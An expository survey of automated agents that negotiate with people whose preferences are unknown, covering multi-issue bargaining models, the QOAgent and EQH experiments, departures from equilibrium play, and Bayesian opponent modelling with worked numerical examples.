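# Automated agents that bargain with people whose preferences are unknown

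## The bargaining setting and the two sets of unknown preferences

An automated negotiator is a computer program that bargains over the terms of an agreement, usually on behalf of a person or an organisation. Researchers have built such programs since the 1980s, for board games, disputes between states, job offers, online purchases and the sale of electricity between neighbours. Many of them have bargained only with other programs. Bargaining with a person is harder, because people tend to keep their preferences to themselves and do not always calculate their best move. In *Human-Agent Decision-making*, Kraus (2016) surveys agents that her group at Bar-Ilan University in Israel built to bargain with people. She suggests that they could train human negotiators, support them and, in some applications, replace them.

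In the usual case, called bilateral multi-issue negotiation, two parties have several matters to settle. Each matter is an *issue* with a fixed list of possible values. In talks about a job, salary is an issue, and its values might be $7,000, $12,000 and $20,000 a month. An offer names a value for some or all of the issues. The agent bargains on behalf of its *user* with a *counterpart*, who is here usually a person too. A *domain* is one complete scenario, consisting of the issues and their values, the points each party gets for each outcome, the deadline and the penalty for delay.

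### How the talks run

Most models of bargaining use the alternating offers protocol. One party proposes a deal, and the other either accepts it or rejects it and makes a counteroffer. They take turns until they agree or run out of time. *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (Keskin, Buzcu and colleagues, 2026), a study in which 66 people negotiated with a humanoid robot, still describes this as the general model for bargaining between a human and an agent.

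The Bar-Ilan experiments used a looser protocol, closer to real conversation. *GPNEG* (Lin, Kraus and Wilkenfeld, 2007) describes the software that ran it, a training tool in which a person negotiates with another person or with an automated agent called the QOAgent. Time is divided into periods, and each side may send as many messages as it likes within a period. Accepting an offer commits both sides, but either side can back out of a query or promise even after the other has accepted it. Players can also send comments and threats from a prepared list, and they can type a reason when they reject an offer.

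An offer, query or promise may cover all the issues or only a few. A pair can agree on the salary, commit to it and move on to working hours, then return to the salary later if they find something better. Neither side can withdraw from what they have already agreed except by ending the talks. These exchanges give an agent more evidence of what its counterpart wants than strict alternation does, though some of this evidence is weak because a negotiator can make a non-binding promise without giving anything up.

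Bonardi's seminar slides on the formal model, *Negociating with bounded rational agents in environments with incomplete information*, list three ways the talks can end. The parties may reach a full agreement, which settles every issue. Either party may opt out, which stops the talks at once and has its own payoff for each side. Or the deadline may pass. In that case, the parties have a partial agreement if they have settled some issues, and if they have settled none, each gets the status quo outcome, a payoff that the domain fixes in advance. The model also assigns every issue a default value, so that partial agreements can be scored in the same way as full ones.

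A domain may also add or subtract a fixed number of points for each period that passes, and this number can differ between the parties. Someone who loses points each period and would do badly under the status quo has good reason to settle early, while someone who gains points by waiting can hold out.

### Additive utility

An agent has to compare deals, and a domain with half a dozen issues may contain more than a thousand of them. Most designs do this with an additive utility function. Write a deal as o = (o₁, …, oₙ), where oᵢ is the value that the deal gives to issue i. For each issue the party has a small table of points, uᵢ, and the utility of the whole deal is the sum of the entries:

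u(o) = u₁(o₁) + u₂(o₂) + … + uₙ(oₙ) = Σ uᵢ(oᵢ)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a job candidate's tables give 150 points for a salary of $12,000, 60 for work as a programmer, 40 for a company car, 30 for a pension contribution of 10%, 90 for promotion within two years and 50 for a nine-hour day. A contract with all of these is worth 420 points to the candidate. If the candidate loses 8 points a period and the parties sign after five periods, the contract is worth 380.

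Many papers write the same function with weights. Keskin and colleagues give each issue a weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and use a function Vᵢ to rate each value of the issue between 0 and 1. The product wᵢVᵢ(oᵢ) replaces uᵢ(oᵢ), and the issues with the largest weights matter most to that party.

An additive function needs only about twenty numbers, in six tables of three or four entries each, while scoring every possible contract separately would take over a thousand. But it has to give the company car the same 40 points whatever the salary and hours, and some real preferences depend on such combinations. *Negotiating with bounded rational agents in environments with incomplete information* (2008), Lin, Kraus, Wilkenfeld and Barry's main paper on the QOAgent, states that the agent can adapt to any domain as long as additive utilities can express the negotiators' preferences.

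In the laboratory, the points usually come from a *score sheet*, which stands in for the subject's own preferences. Lin and colleagues told subjects to play by their score functions and get the best agreement they could. A calculator in their tool showed what any deal was worth to the player and to each version of the counterpart the player might be facing.

### Trading across issues

Parties to a negotiation usually have different priorities, which lets them increase the total value they share. If they cared equally about every issue and wanted opposite things, one party could gain a point only if the other lost one, and they could only divide a fixed total. Negotiation theorists call dividing the total *distributive* bargaining and increasing it *integrative* bargaining. Yang and Nyarko (2026) note in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* that most negotiations involve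 both.

Take two issues from a job contract, again with invented points:

| Value | Candidate | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Pension 0% | 0 | 100 |
| Pension 10% | 20 | 50 |
| Pension 20% | 40 | 0 |
| 8-hour day | 120 | 0 |
| 9-hour day | 60 | 15 |
| 10-hour day | 0 | 30 |

The natural compromise is to meet in the middle on both issues, with a 10% pension and a nine-hour day. That gives the candidate 80 points and the employer 65. If the candidate instead gives up the pension and the employer concedes the eight-hour day, the candidate gets 120 points and the employer 100. Both do better, even though each has lost one issue outright. The compromise was therefore not *Pareto-efficient*, since a deal is Pareto-efficient only if neither side can do better without the other doing worse. The trade is Pareto-efficient because any change to it would leave at least one of them with fewer points.

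The trade works only because this candidate cares more about hours than about the pension. If the candidate had the opposite priorities, with up to 120 points for the pension and up to 40 for the hours, the same package would be worth 40 points to them, half as much as the compromise. So an agent acting for the employer needs some idea of the candidate's table, as well as its own, to find the good trade.

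People often miss such trades. Yang and Nyarko cite a meta-analysis of 32 studies in which parties who wanted the same outcome on an issue failed to get it in one in five agreements. They attribute this partly to the difficulty of searching through combinations and partly to caution, since whoever discloses bears the risk of exploitation but shares the gains with the other side.

Their own experiment, from January 2026, suggests that negotiators often miss deals both sides would prefer. Pairs drawn from 344 participants negotiated the sale of a web domain. In the treatment group, the language model GPT-4.1 then interviewed each party in confidence and drafted a replacement deal, which took effect only if both accepted it. Both accepted 87% of the time. The drafts seldom changed the price and instead added other kinds of terms that the participants' own contracts almost never contained. Acceptance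 reflects the parties' own judgment and is a less strict test than scoring the deal in points, but people in the treatment group were also more satisfied with their final agreement than those in the control group, by 0.74 on a seven-point scale.

### The job-candidate and tobacco domains

Lin and colleagues tested the QOAgent in two domains, and the group used both again for a later agent. In the first, an employer and a candidate settle the terms of a contract after a successful interview. They have six values to agree on:

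| Issue | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Monthly salary | $7,000; $12,000; $20,000 |
| Job description | quality assurance; programmer; team manager; project manager |
| Company car | yes; no; no agreement |
| Pension contribution | 0%; 10%; 20%; no agreement |
| Promotion track | fast (2 years); slow (4 years); no agreement |
| Working day | 8, 9 or 10 hours |

That makes 3 × 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 1,296 possible deals. (Lin and colleagues count five issues, because they group the car and the pension under social benefits.) If the deadline passes, the employer hires the candidate on a standard contract that neither can renegotiate for a year. If the employer opts out, the project that needed the new recruit is delayed and may collapse. If the candidate opts out, the employer speaks badly of the candidate to the heads of other large companies. Both sides lose points as time passes, because the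 good impression the candidate made fades, and so does the candidate's enthusiasm for the firm.

In the second domain, England and Zimbabwe meet at a summit to negotiate an agreement under the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control. They must settle the size of a Global Tobacco Fund for countries that depend on growing tobacco ($10 billion, $50 billion, $100 billion or no agreement) and how much England will cut its other aid (no cut, half the fund's size, its full size or no agreement). Zimbabwe can lower or raise its tariffs and England can reduce or increase its imports, or they can leave either issue unsettled. The last issue is a forum for similar arrangements on other health problems (a new fund, a committee to discuss one, a committee to draw up an agenda or no agreement). These options give 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 576 possible deals. The two sides' interests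 clash over the fund and the aid, but the domain is designed to allow joint gains, since both may prefer some of the same options on trade and the forum.

If the summit produces nothing, Zimbabwe suffers far more than England, because it loses the aid, while England loses face but saves money. England also gains from delay, because it pays later. If England opted out, it would impose trade sanctions, including a ban on Zimbabwean tobacco, and keep its contribution to the fund. If Zimbabwe opted out, it would boycott British goods and forgo the aid.

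| | Employer | Candidate | England | Zimbabwe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of scores | 170 to 620 | 60 to 635 | −575 to 895 | −680 to 830 |
| Status quo at the start | 240 | −160 | 150 | −610 |
| Change per period | −6 | −8 | +12 | −16 |

Both domains allow at most 14 periods of two minutes each. Over all 14, England would gain 168 points and Zimbabwe would lose 224. Zimbabwe's status quo value is also only 70 points above the bottom of its range, so almost any deal is better for it than no deal. The candidate in the job domain is in a similar position, since even a deal worth 60 is far better than −160, whereas the employer should prefer the standard contract to the worst deals available. Lin and colleagues describe the two status quo values in the job domain as "quite similar", which is true only by comparison with the tobacco domain. They also judge the candidate to be the stronger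 side for a psychological reason, that the status quo brings a job anyway, although the employer looks stronger on points alone.

Each role in each domain has three possible *types*, each with its own utility function. One type takes a long-term view, one takes a short-term view, and one leans towards compromise. A short-term Zimbabwe, for instance, insists on trade concessions and as much immediate assistance as it can get, while a short-term England wants to keep present costs down. Every player knows the counterpart's three possible utility functions but not which one is real. Negotiators outside a laboratory know less, because nobody gives them a list of the counterpart's possible utility functions.

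### The counterpart's preferences and the user's

An agent that negotiates for the candidate may be unsure which employer it is facing. It may also be unsure about the candidate's preferences, such as whether she would take a lower salary for a shorter day, and how much lower. Baarslag and Gerding's *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation* treats these two uncertainties separately. The *opponent model* is the agent's estimate of how likely the counterpart is to accept each offer (other designs estimate the counterpart's utilities), and the *user model* is its estimate of what each offer is worth to the user.

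The agent needs different methods to learn the counterpart's preferences and the user's. The counterpart has reasons to conceal or mislead, so the agent has to infer their preferences from what they offer, accept and turn down. These moves arise in the ordinary course of the talks, but they are often ambiguous and may be strategic. The user is on the agent's side and can simply answer questions, but each question takes time and patience, which Baarslag and Gerding subtract from the user's final score. The agent therefore has to decide which questions are worth asking.

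If an agent misreads the counterpart, its offer will often just be rejected, and it can try again while time remains, but if it misreads its user, it may sign a deal the user never wanted. Baarslag and Gerding guard against this by letting their agent send or accept only offers whose value to the user it has already learned. Baarslag and Kaisers (2017) point out in *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation* that the agent's models of the user and the counterpart still depend on each other, because only some deals are likely and knowing what the user thinks of the others may be of very little use.

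Baarslag and Kaisers also observed that the great majority of agents at the time assumed a complete user model from the start. The QOAgent is one of them, since it receives its own side's score function along with the domain. Later work has relaxed this assumption. In the 2020 Automated Negotiation League, an international contest described in *Baseline Strategies for the ANAC Automated Negotiation League*, each agent started with only a partial ranking of outcomes from its user and was penalized for every further query. *Querying User Preferences in Automated Negotiation* distinguishes "offline" methods, which question the user before the talks begin, from "online" methods, which do so during the bargaining. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), an experiment on how a user's presence changes an agent's bargaining, one user's instructions set private values of 2 points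 per book, 1 per hat and 2 per ball, for guiding the agent in private.

### Earlier agents and their assumptions

Most designers before the QOAgent made assumptions that removed at least one of the difficulties posed by the counterpart. In Lin and colleagues' classification, some earlier agents had complete information, meaning that they knew the counterpart's preferences. Others were designed for a rational counterpart, one who maximises expected utility and follows an *equilibrium strategy*, which is a best reply if the other side also plays its best reply. Methods that learned about the counterpart with neural networks or genetic algorithms needed more time than a single short negotiation allows.

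Earlier agents had bargained with people. Kraus's group had built one for a scenario about a fishing dispute between Canada and Spain, in which both sides had full information. Diplomat, a still older program, played the board game Diplomacy against people without knowing their goals. Lin and Kraus write in *Automated Negotiations*, a review of agents tested against people, that Diplomat's main disadvantage was that it could only play Diplomacy.

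Lin and colleagues dropped both assumptions together, which makes the problem harder than dropping either one alone. If the counterpart always played perfectly, an agent could in principle infer from each offer the preferences that would make it the best move. But a person's strange offer may reflect either an unusual preference or a mistake. Lin and colleagues kept only a much weaker assumption. Lin and Kraus state in their review that people may not maximise expected utility, but that given two offers, they will prefer the one with the higher utility.

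## How people depart from equilibrium bargaining

Game theorists usually analyze talks with a deadline using the *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, a strict form of equilibrium in which each side's strategy remains a best reply at every point the talks could reach, including points that equilibrium play would never lead to. Kraus's group based its fishing-dispute agent on such an equilibrium, and the agent's first talks with people went badly.

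### The fishing dispute

The scenario that *Resolving crises through automated bilateral negotiations* (Kraus, Hoz-Weiss and colleagues, 2008) gave its subjects is based on a 1995 incident in which a Canadian patrol vessel fired on and captured a Spanish trawler in the North Atlantic. Canada and Spain must agree on a total catch of 1 to 54 tons. Each extra ton lowers Canada's score by 5 points and raises Spain's by 10, as does each period of delay. Canada can also pay to retire up to 20 Spanish ships, which benefits both countries, and Spain can cut its fleet's pollution, which helps Canada but hurts Spain. Both can impose trade sanctions.

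Either country can opt out by using military force, with an uncertain result. On the opening figures, force is worth about 425 points on average to Canada and 295 to Spain. Even its worst catch limit is worth more to each side, at 435 points for Canada and 420 for Spain. Both sides know all these numbers.

With full information, the agent can work backwards from the deadline. In the last period, whichever side proposes will choose its favorite among the deals that both sides prefer over both force and the status quo. One period earlier, both sides can foresee this. Each is equally likely to be the one whose proposal counts, so neither will accept a deal worth less to it than the average of the two possible last-period deals. By repeating this step back to the first period, the agent can work out what to offer in each period, and a counterpart who had done the same calculation would accept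 at once.

People had not calculated the equilibrium deal. In preliminary trials they became frustrated with the agent, and the talks often ended without a deal. Kraus and colleagues give no figures for these trials, but Kraus later attributed the frustration mainly to the agent's rigidity. The equilibrium deal stayed the same as time passed, so the agent never compromised. This is sensible in theory, because the first offer already reflects everything both sides know, but a person who turns down an offer expects a better one to follow.

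The group kept the backward calculation and added rules of thumb. The resulting agent, EQH, accepts offers that fall short of its target by up to a set margin. It pads its first offer, asking for a higher or lower catch than it wants, to leave room for concessions. Although only the catch limit is binding, EQH assumes that people keep their promises, so it also bargains over ships and pollution. Its owner sets the margin and the padding before the talks.

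Another rule covers opting out, which rational players would never do in this scenario but people might. If EQH would do better by using force first than by letting its counterpart do so, it looks for threats and for comments that the talks are heading somewhere dangerous. If these lead it to expect the counterpart to opt out, it opts out first.

Kraus and colleagues then ran 45 simulations with computer science students at Bar-Ilan, who could earn up to five extra points on their course grade. Two students played each other in 15 of them, EQH played Spain in 14 and it played Canada in 16. The average scores were:

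| Players | Canada, agreements only | Spain, agreements only | Canada, all talks | Spain, all talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 612 | 723 | 595 | 669 |
| Person as Canada, EQH as Spain | 599 | 845 | 588 | 808 |
| EQH as Canada, person as Spain | 607 | 827 | 554 | 731 |

EQH scored significantly higher than people when playing Spain and about the same when playing Canada. Kraus's later survey reports that it scored higher in both roles, but in the original figures, its score as Canada was slightly lower than people's.

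Agreements that involved EQH were also worth more to the two sides together, averaging 1,440 points, compared with 1,336 for agreements between two students. Both countries gained from each additional ship retired, up to 20. Pairs of students retired an average of 13.5 ships, while pairs that included EQH averaged 20.

Equilibrium reasoning can also make an agent too generous with people in some respects, even when it is too stubborn in others. Students playing Spain against other students settled for a catch limit of 23.6 tons on average, but EQH, playing Canada, agreed to 31.2. Its strategy assumed that Spain would hold out for its full equilibrium share, so it conceded nearly eight tons that human players of Canada had kept. It made up the loss through better terms on ships and pollution.

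In another 48 simulations at the University of Maryland, EQH played Spain against politics students and averaged 848 points per agreement, almost exactly its Bar-Ilan score. The Maryland students averaged 568, significantly less than the Israelis, even though they had training in negotiation. Kraus and colleagues suspect that the Israeli computer scientists played for points, while the politics students negotiated the way they thought people should. None of these experiments compared EQH with a version without the added rules, so they cannot show how much each rule contributed.

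### Equilibrium offers when preferences are private

In the job and tobacco domains, neither side knows the other's type. The equilibrium concept for this situation is the *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, in which each side's strategy is a best reply given its beliefs about the type it faces. The QOAgent's designers computed one for these domains but never ran an agent that played it against people. According to Kraus, they compared the equilibrium offers with the deals that people reached with each other. The offers gave the counterpart far less than people obtained from a human partner, and the designers concluded that people would have refused them.

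In *Modeling Agents Based on Aspiration Adaptation Theory*, Rosenfeld and Kraus compare the agreements people reached with the equilibrium. The average agreement between people was worth 452.83 points in the job domain, against 569.43 for the equilibrium, and 326.61 in the tobacco domain, against 816.93. The tobacco equilibrium score is close to the most that either country can score, which fits Kraus's account of offers that left little for the other side. Rosenfeld and Kraus treat the gap as a measure of how far people fall short, but an agent would earn the equilibrium score only if its counterpart accepted the equilibrium offer. They also write that the equilibrium agent often failed to reach agreement with people. No such negotiations took place, so this is a prediction, though the fishing trials make it plausible.

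*A Study of Computational and Human Strategies in Revelation Games*, by Peled, Gal and Kraus, tested equilibrium agents against people. In these games, two players can each truthfully disclose private information before they bargain for two rounds. The researchers hoped the agents would do well, because people often follow equilibrium strategies when they decide whether to disclose. But Kraus reports that people outscored the agents, which did worse in the bargaining. In the first round, the agents made generous offers that people mostly accepted but that earned the agents little. In the last round, they made very selfish offers, and people rejected most of them.

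Equilibrium play sometimes does well. Kraus also lists a three-player contract game in which an agent playing a subgame-perfect equilibrium strategy did significantly better than people in one of the roles.

### Unfair offers from people and from computers

A person who rejects a selfish final offer may be giving up money and gaining nothing. Economists study this choice with the *ultimatum game*. One player proposes how to split a sum, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the split is rejected, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, so a proposer who knew this would offer the smallest amount possible. In practice, proposers most often offer about half the sum, and responders reject offers of around 20% of it about half the time.

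Sanfey (2003), in *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, tested whether people respond differently to offers from a person and offers from a computer. Nineteen people responded to proposals for splitting $10 while lying in a brain scanner. Ten proposals appeared to come from people they had just met, and ten from a computer. The two sets were identical because the experimenters had secretly fixed the "human" offers too. Participants accepted every even split. They rejected offers of $1 and $2 significantly more often when they believed a person had made them.

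Lin and Kraus kept the weak assumption that people given two offers will prefer the one with the higher utility. These rejections also violate that assumption if utility means only the responder's own money. It can hold if utility also includes a dislike of unfair treatment, but then the points on a score sheet leave out part of what a person wants.

The experiment gives only limited support for the idea that an agent can make harsher offers than a person could if it identifies itself as a computer. The experiment had no counteroffers, and its computer played alone, whereas a person stands to gain from an unfair split when an agent bargains for a user. In the fishing simulations, Kraus and colleagues had the impression that students could rarely tell whether they were facing EQH or another student, so those results are weak evidence of how people treat an agent when they know it is one.

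### Noisy choice, aspirations and anchors

If people do not play the equilibrium, an agent needs some other account of how they choose. One option is to keep the idea that people pursue utility and add random error. In the *logit* or *quantal response* model, a person facing m options with utilities u₁ to uₘ chooses option j with probability

P(j) = e^(λuⱼ) / (e^(λu₁) + … + e^(λuₘ))

The number λ, which is zero or more, measures how reliably a person picks better options. At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows the person becomes almost certain to choose the best option. Suppose three offers are worth 0, 2 and 10 points to a person. With λ = 0.1, they choose these offers about 20%, 25% and 55% of the time. With λ = 1, they choose the best offer more than 99.9% of the time.

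An agent can estimate λ during an interaction. In *Modeling Bounded Rationality of Agents During Interactions*, Guo and Gmytrasiewicz start with a range of possible values and use Bayes' rule to give more weight to those that make the observed choices likely. In their example, which uses the same three utilities, the observer at first estimates a 98.8% chance that the other party will choose the best option, then lowers this to 55% after seeing it choose each option once.

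This update is simple when the observer knows the utilities. Guo and Gmytrasiewicz show that it is much harder to compute when the other party's preferences are also unknown, as they usually are in a negotiation. Lin and colleagues knew of the logit model when they designed the QOAgent but preferred to avoid a separate mechanism for noise in the counterpart's actions.

The model also fails to fit behavior in the ultimatum game if utility is money. It never makes a responder more likely to reject $2 than to accept it, and it predicts the typical rejection rate of one half only at λ = 0, where responders would also reject half of all even splits. Sanfey's participants rejected no even splits, so random error cannot explain both results unless utility depends on more than money.

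The economist Reinhard Selten developed *aspiration adaptation theory* for problems in which people cannot, or do not, combine their goals into a single score. They rank the goals by urgency and set an aspiration level for each, a value that would be good enough. They try to raise the aspiration level of the most urgent goal first. If they cannot meet all their aspirations together, they lower one and try again. A job candidate might begin by wanting $20,000 and an eight-hour day, then accept $12,000 to keep the eight-hour day, without working out how many points the lower salary would take off their overall score.

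Rosenfeld and Kraus looked for this pattern in the logs of 47 negotiations between people in the job domain and 56 in the tobacco domain. The subjects had score sheets and could have compared whole packages, but in a typical turn they raised their demands on only 1.3 to 1.4 issues and lowered them on about as many, out of six issues in one domain and five in the other. Their priorities also did not simply follow the points. The size of the tobacco fund carried half the weight in the score, but people revised their positions on other aid and on the health forum more often.

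The small changes between offers in the logs are weak evidence for the theory, because the QOAgent and its successor, the KBAgent, changed between 1.16 and 1.55 issues at a time even though their designers did not base either agent on the theory. The size of the changes therefore doesn't distinguish a negotiator who has aspirations from one who ranks whole deals by score. People's neglect of the fund is stronger evidence, but they may also have left it alone because the two countries' interests clashed there and they expected no movement.

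Rosenfeld and Kraus have more direct evidence from a shopping problem, in which 53 people described how they would look for a cheap television when every extra store visit has a cost. The best rule is to buy as soon as the price falls below a fixed threshold, but none of the 53 described it exactly. Five judges, one of them an author, classed an average of 27.6 of the strategies, only just over half, as consistent with aspiration adaptation. These shoppers held out for a low price at first, then settled for the best price found after a certain number of stores. A later Bar-Ilan agent, NegoChat, uses aspiration adaptation to decide which issue to raise next.

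*Anchoring* is the narrower idea that people's judgments stay close to the first figure they see. *Assessing Common Errors Students Make When Negotiating* (Johnson, Roediger and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a tactic in which a very strong opening offer helps a negotiator claim more value. EQH's padded first offer may have had this effect, though its designers padded it to leave room for bargaining. Anchoring is hard to fit into the logit model, in which the chance of accepting an offer depends only on the utilities of the current options. If anchoring holds, people may be more likely to accept the same offer after a harsh opening than after a mild one.

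### How well people read their counterpart

Equilibrium analysis with private preferences also assumes that each side draws the right conclusions from the other's moves. Johnson and colleagues tested how well people do this in 477 ten-minute negotiations between a person and one of four automated agents. The two sides divided gold, iron, spices and bananas. Both valued gold and spices equally, but a bar of iron was worth 3 points to the person and 1 to the agent, and a shipment of bananas was worth 1 to the person and 3 to the agent. With five of each, giving all the iron to the person and all the bananas to the agent yielded 30 points in total, while the reverse yielded 10.

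When asked afterwards to rank the agent's priorities, the participants generally did poorly. Those who ranked them more accurately tended to have higher joint scores (a correlation of 0.45) and, less strongly, higher scores of their own (0.30). Skilled negotiators may be better at both judging priorities and making deals, so the correlations do not prove that understanding the counterpart produced the better deals. Johnson and colleagues point to a common error, the *fixed-pie bias*, in which people assume that the counterpart wants the same things they do and so see no reason to look for a trade of iron for bananas.

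The participants usually had enough information to do better. Johnson and colleagues gave the same logs to a simple program that counted what the agent claimed in its offers and what it said it liked. The most accurate third of participants matched the program, and the rest did significantly worse. An agent therefore cannot rely on a person to work out its priorities from its offers, even when it has stated some of them.

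People also gave the agents little to learn from. They made an average of 3.7 offers and 2.1 statements about their preferences, compared with 5.8 offers and 9.9 statements in an earlier set of negotiations between people.

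## Inferring a counterpart's preferences from offers and replies

Two people may exchange as few as ten bids in a negotiation, while two programs can exchange thousands in less than a minute, as Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues (2015) note in *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation*, a survey of opponent models. People make up for some of the missing bids by telling each other what they want. The survey also found that although the models vary, most rely on the same few learning techniques.

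A designer has to decide how many possible preferences the agent should consider. A short list is quick to search but may leave out the person's actual preferences, while a long one may require more evidence than the person will provide. The agent also needs an assumption about how people choose their offers, because without one it can't infer their preferences from those offers.

### The QOAgent's learning step

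The QOAgent uses a very short list, the three types that the domain supplies for the other role. It begins by giving each type the same probability, one third. When an offer o arrives, it revises these probabilities with Bayes' rule:

P(type i | o) = P(o | type i) × P(type i) / Σⱼ P(o | type j) × P(type j)

Here P(type i) is the agent's belief, before the offer, that the counterpart is of type i, and P(o | type i), the *likelihood*, is the chance that a counterpart of that type would make offer o. The agent uses the result as its starting belief for the next move. Lin and colleagues chose this method because it can work within a single short negotiation.

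The agent still needs the likelihoods, and nobody knows how often a short-term Zimbabwe would propose a given deal. The QOAgent uses the *Luce number* in their place, which is the deal's utility to that type divided by the summed utilities of all possible deals:

lu(o | type i) = uᵢ(o) / Σₓ uᵢ(x)

If all utilities are positive, dividing each deal's utility by the sum of all the utilities gives probabilities that rank the deals in the same order as the utilities do. This model assumes that a person is twice as likely to offer a deal worth twice as much to them. It usually links choice to preference much more weakly than the logit model, in which the odds grow exponentially with the difference in utility.

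Bonardi works through a small case. Alice and Bob are choosing between a movie and a basketball game, on Friday or Saturday, so there are four possible deals. Bob's agent considers two types of Alice equally likely. Alice proposes basketball on Friday, which has a Luce number of 0.21 for the first type and 0.29 for the second. The new probability of the first type is

0.21 × 0.5 / (0.21 × 0.5 + 0.29 × 0.5) = 0.42

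and that of the second is 0.58. If Alice made three offers with these likelihoods, the probabilities would be about 0.28 and 0.72. It would take ten to bring the second type above 95%.

The agent also updates its beliefs when the counterpart replies to the agent's offers. Bonardi's slides use the Luce number to estimate the chance that the counterpart accepts, so an acceptance favors the types with higher Luce numbers for that deal. A rejection should count against those types, but if the agent took the chance of rejection to be one minus the Luce number, it would learn almost nothing from a rejection in the job domain. With 1,296 possible deals, the average Luce number is below 0.001, so the agent would expect every type to reject nearly every deal.

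After each update, the QOAgent assumes the counterpart is of the most probable type and uses that type's utility function to choose its next offer.

### Weak points of the method

It is unclear how often the QOAgent picked the right type. Keskin, Buzcu and Aydoğan (2023) point out in *Conflict-based negotiation strategy for human-agent negotiation* that its designers studied how well the agent negotiated overall, but not how accurate its model was. The formulas do show where the model could go wrong.

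Luce numbers need positive utilities, but scores in the tobacco domain go down to −575 for England and −680 for Zimbabwe. A negative score can produce a negative probability, so the agent has to rescale the scores first, and how it does so affects what it learns. Suppose a deal is worth 800 points to one type of Zimbabwe and 200 to another, and the average deal is worth the same to both. If the agent adds 680 to every score, so that the lowest becomes zero, the deal raises its belief in the first type from 50% to 63%. If it adds 2,000, the belief rises only to 56%, even though neither addition changes what anyone prefers. Adding 680 also gives a type's worst deal a likelihood of zero if that deal scores −680, so a single mistaken offer could permanently rule out the true type.

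Beliefs may also change slowly, because the ratios between the types' likelihoods tend to be close to 1. Suppose each of an employer's offers is worth 500 points to the true type and 400 to the two others, and all three types have the same average value across all deals. After four such offers, the probability of the true type has risen from 33% to only 55%. The people Johnson and colleagues studied made slightly fewer than four offers on average. Bayes' rule depends only on the likelihood ratios, so the tiny Luce numbers in a domain with a thousand deals do not by themselves slow the learning.

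Such caution keeps one careless offer from misleading the agent much, but the Luce rule is very cautious. The candidate's scores run from 60 to 635, so the rule makes the best deal less than eleven times as likely as the worst, although few candidates would propose their worst deal. It also treats repeated offers as independent evidence, so someone who stubbornly sends the same offer three times moves the agent's beliefs as far as someone who makes three different offers with the same likelihoods.

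Bayes' rule only divides probability among the listed types, so the agent can never identify an unlisted type and may become confident in whichever listed type comes closest. Lin and Kraus acknowledge that the finite list keeps the agent from building a dynamic and perhaps more accurate model. The laboratory experiments largely avoided this problem because each subject received one of the listed score functions, though the match may still have been imperfect. Lin and colleagues concluded from their logs that people seemed to give more weight to the content of an offer than to its score, especially in the job domain, which the subjects could more easily identify with.

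Finally, an agent that acts only on the most likely type ignores the chance that it is wrong. In Bonardi's example, the agent would plan for the second type of Alice even though there is a 42% chance that she is the first. Suppose one deal is worth 9 points to the second type and 1 to the first, while another is worth 8 to the second type and 7 to the first. An agent that considers only the second type will judge the 9-point deal more attractive to Alice. But weighted by the probabilities, that deal is worth 5.6 points to her and the other 7.6. Considering one type simplifies the calculation, and the agent can switch types later, but by then it may have made several poor offers.

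### Learning weights and values under assumed concession

Hindriks and Tykhonov (2008), in *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning*, removed the need for a list of complete types. Their agent builds its hypotheses from parts. It assumes additive utility and considers every possible ranking of the issues by importance. If rank 1 is the least important of n issues, an issue with rank r gets the weight

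w = 2r / (n(n + 1))

so four issues have weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. For each issue, the agent also considers several patterns of preference over the values. The counterpart may like the lowest value best, as a buyer does with price, or the highest, or one in between, with the score falling in a straight line on either side. By mixing these patterns according to their probabilities, the agent can approximate more complicated ones.

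The likelihood comes from an assumption about concession. Hindriks and Tykhonov assume that a negotiator opens with the best possible deal for their side and then gives ground steadily. On a scale from 0 to 1, the offer in round t should be worth about 1 − 0.05t to the person who makes it. The agent compares this prediction, u′, with the offer's utility under each hypothesis h:

P(o | h) = (1 / (σ√(2π))) × e^(−(u(o | h) − u′)² / (2σ²))

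The likelihood of an offer under each hypothesis follows a bell curve centred on the utility the agent expects the offer to have for the counterpart. A hypothesis gains probability if it assigns the offer a utility close to the expected one, and loses probability if it assigns a much higher or lower one. The curve's width, σ, represents how uncertain the agent is about the counterpart's pace of concession.

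Suppose that in round 3, when the expected utility is 0.85, an offer is worth 0.85 under one hypothesis and 0.60 under another. If the agent initially considers the two equally likely, then with σ = 0.15 it updates their probabilities to 80% and 20%. Luce numbers would give only 59% and 41% if the two hypotheses had the same total utility. The agent therefore learns much more from a single offer by using the assumption about concession, but that assumption can be wrong. With σ = 0.05, the same offer would almost eliminate the second hypothesis, and Hindriks and Tykhonov warn that too much certainty can produce incorrect results.

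They acknowledge that the assumption may not always be realistic, but argue that negotiators usually have to make some concessions to reach a deal. Ordinary behavior can violate the assumption. For example, someone who opens with a fair compromise will appear to like that compromise best. If they instead repeat their favorite deal for ten rounds, they will appear to value it at only 0.5, because the formula assigns lower values to later offers on the assumption that people concede over time. The negotiators in Rosenfeld and Kraus's logs did not concede steadily either, since they raised about as many demands as they lowered.

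The number of hypotheses also grows quickly. The six issues in the job domain can be ranked in 720 ways. If any value of an issue could be the favorite, there are also 1,296 combinations of patterns, which makes 933,120 hypotheses. Hindriks and Tykhonov therefore developed a faster version that learns the weight and the pattern of each issue separately, using its current best estimates for the other issues. The first offer updates only the patterns because, if it is the person's ideal deal, it shows which values they like but not which issues matter most.

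The agent estimates what a deal is worth to the counterpart by averaging over all the hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities, so it retains uncertainty that the QOAgent discards. In one test with 810,000 possible deals, it played a dealer and scored 0.83, while the buyer scored 0.76. When the dealer was an agent that conceded without modeling the buyer, it scored 0.64 and the buyer scored 0.56. In a larger domain with more than seven million deals, the faster version did about as well as an agent given knowledge of the domain. The counterpart in all of these tests was another program, so the results show that the method can find good trades when the other side concedes in a regular way, but not how well it infers people's preferences.

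*Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) still uses the finite set of hypotheses and the likelihood based on concession, but also uses a language model to extract evidence from the counterpart's messages.

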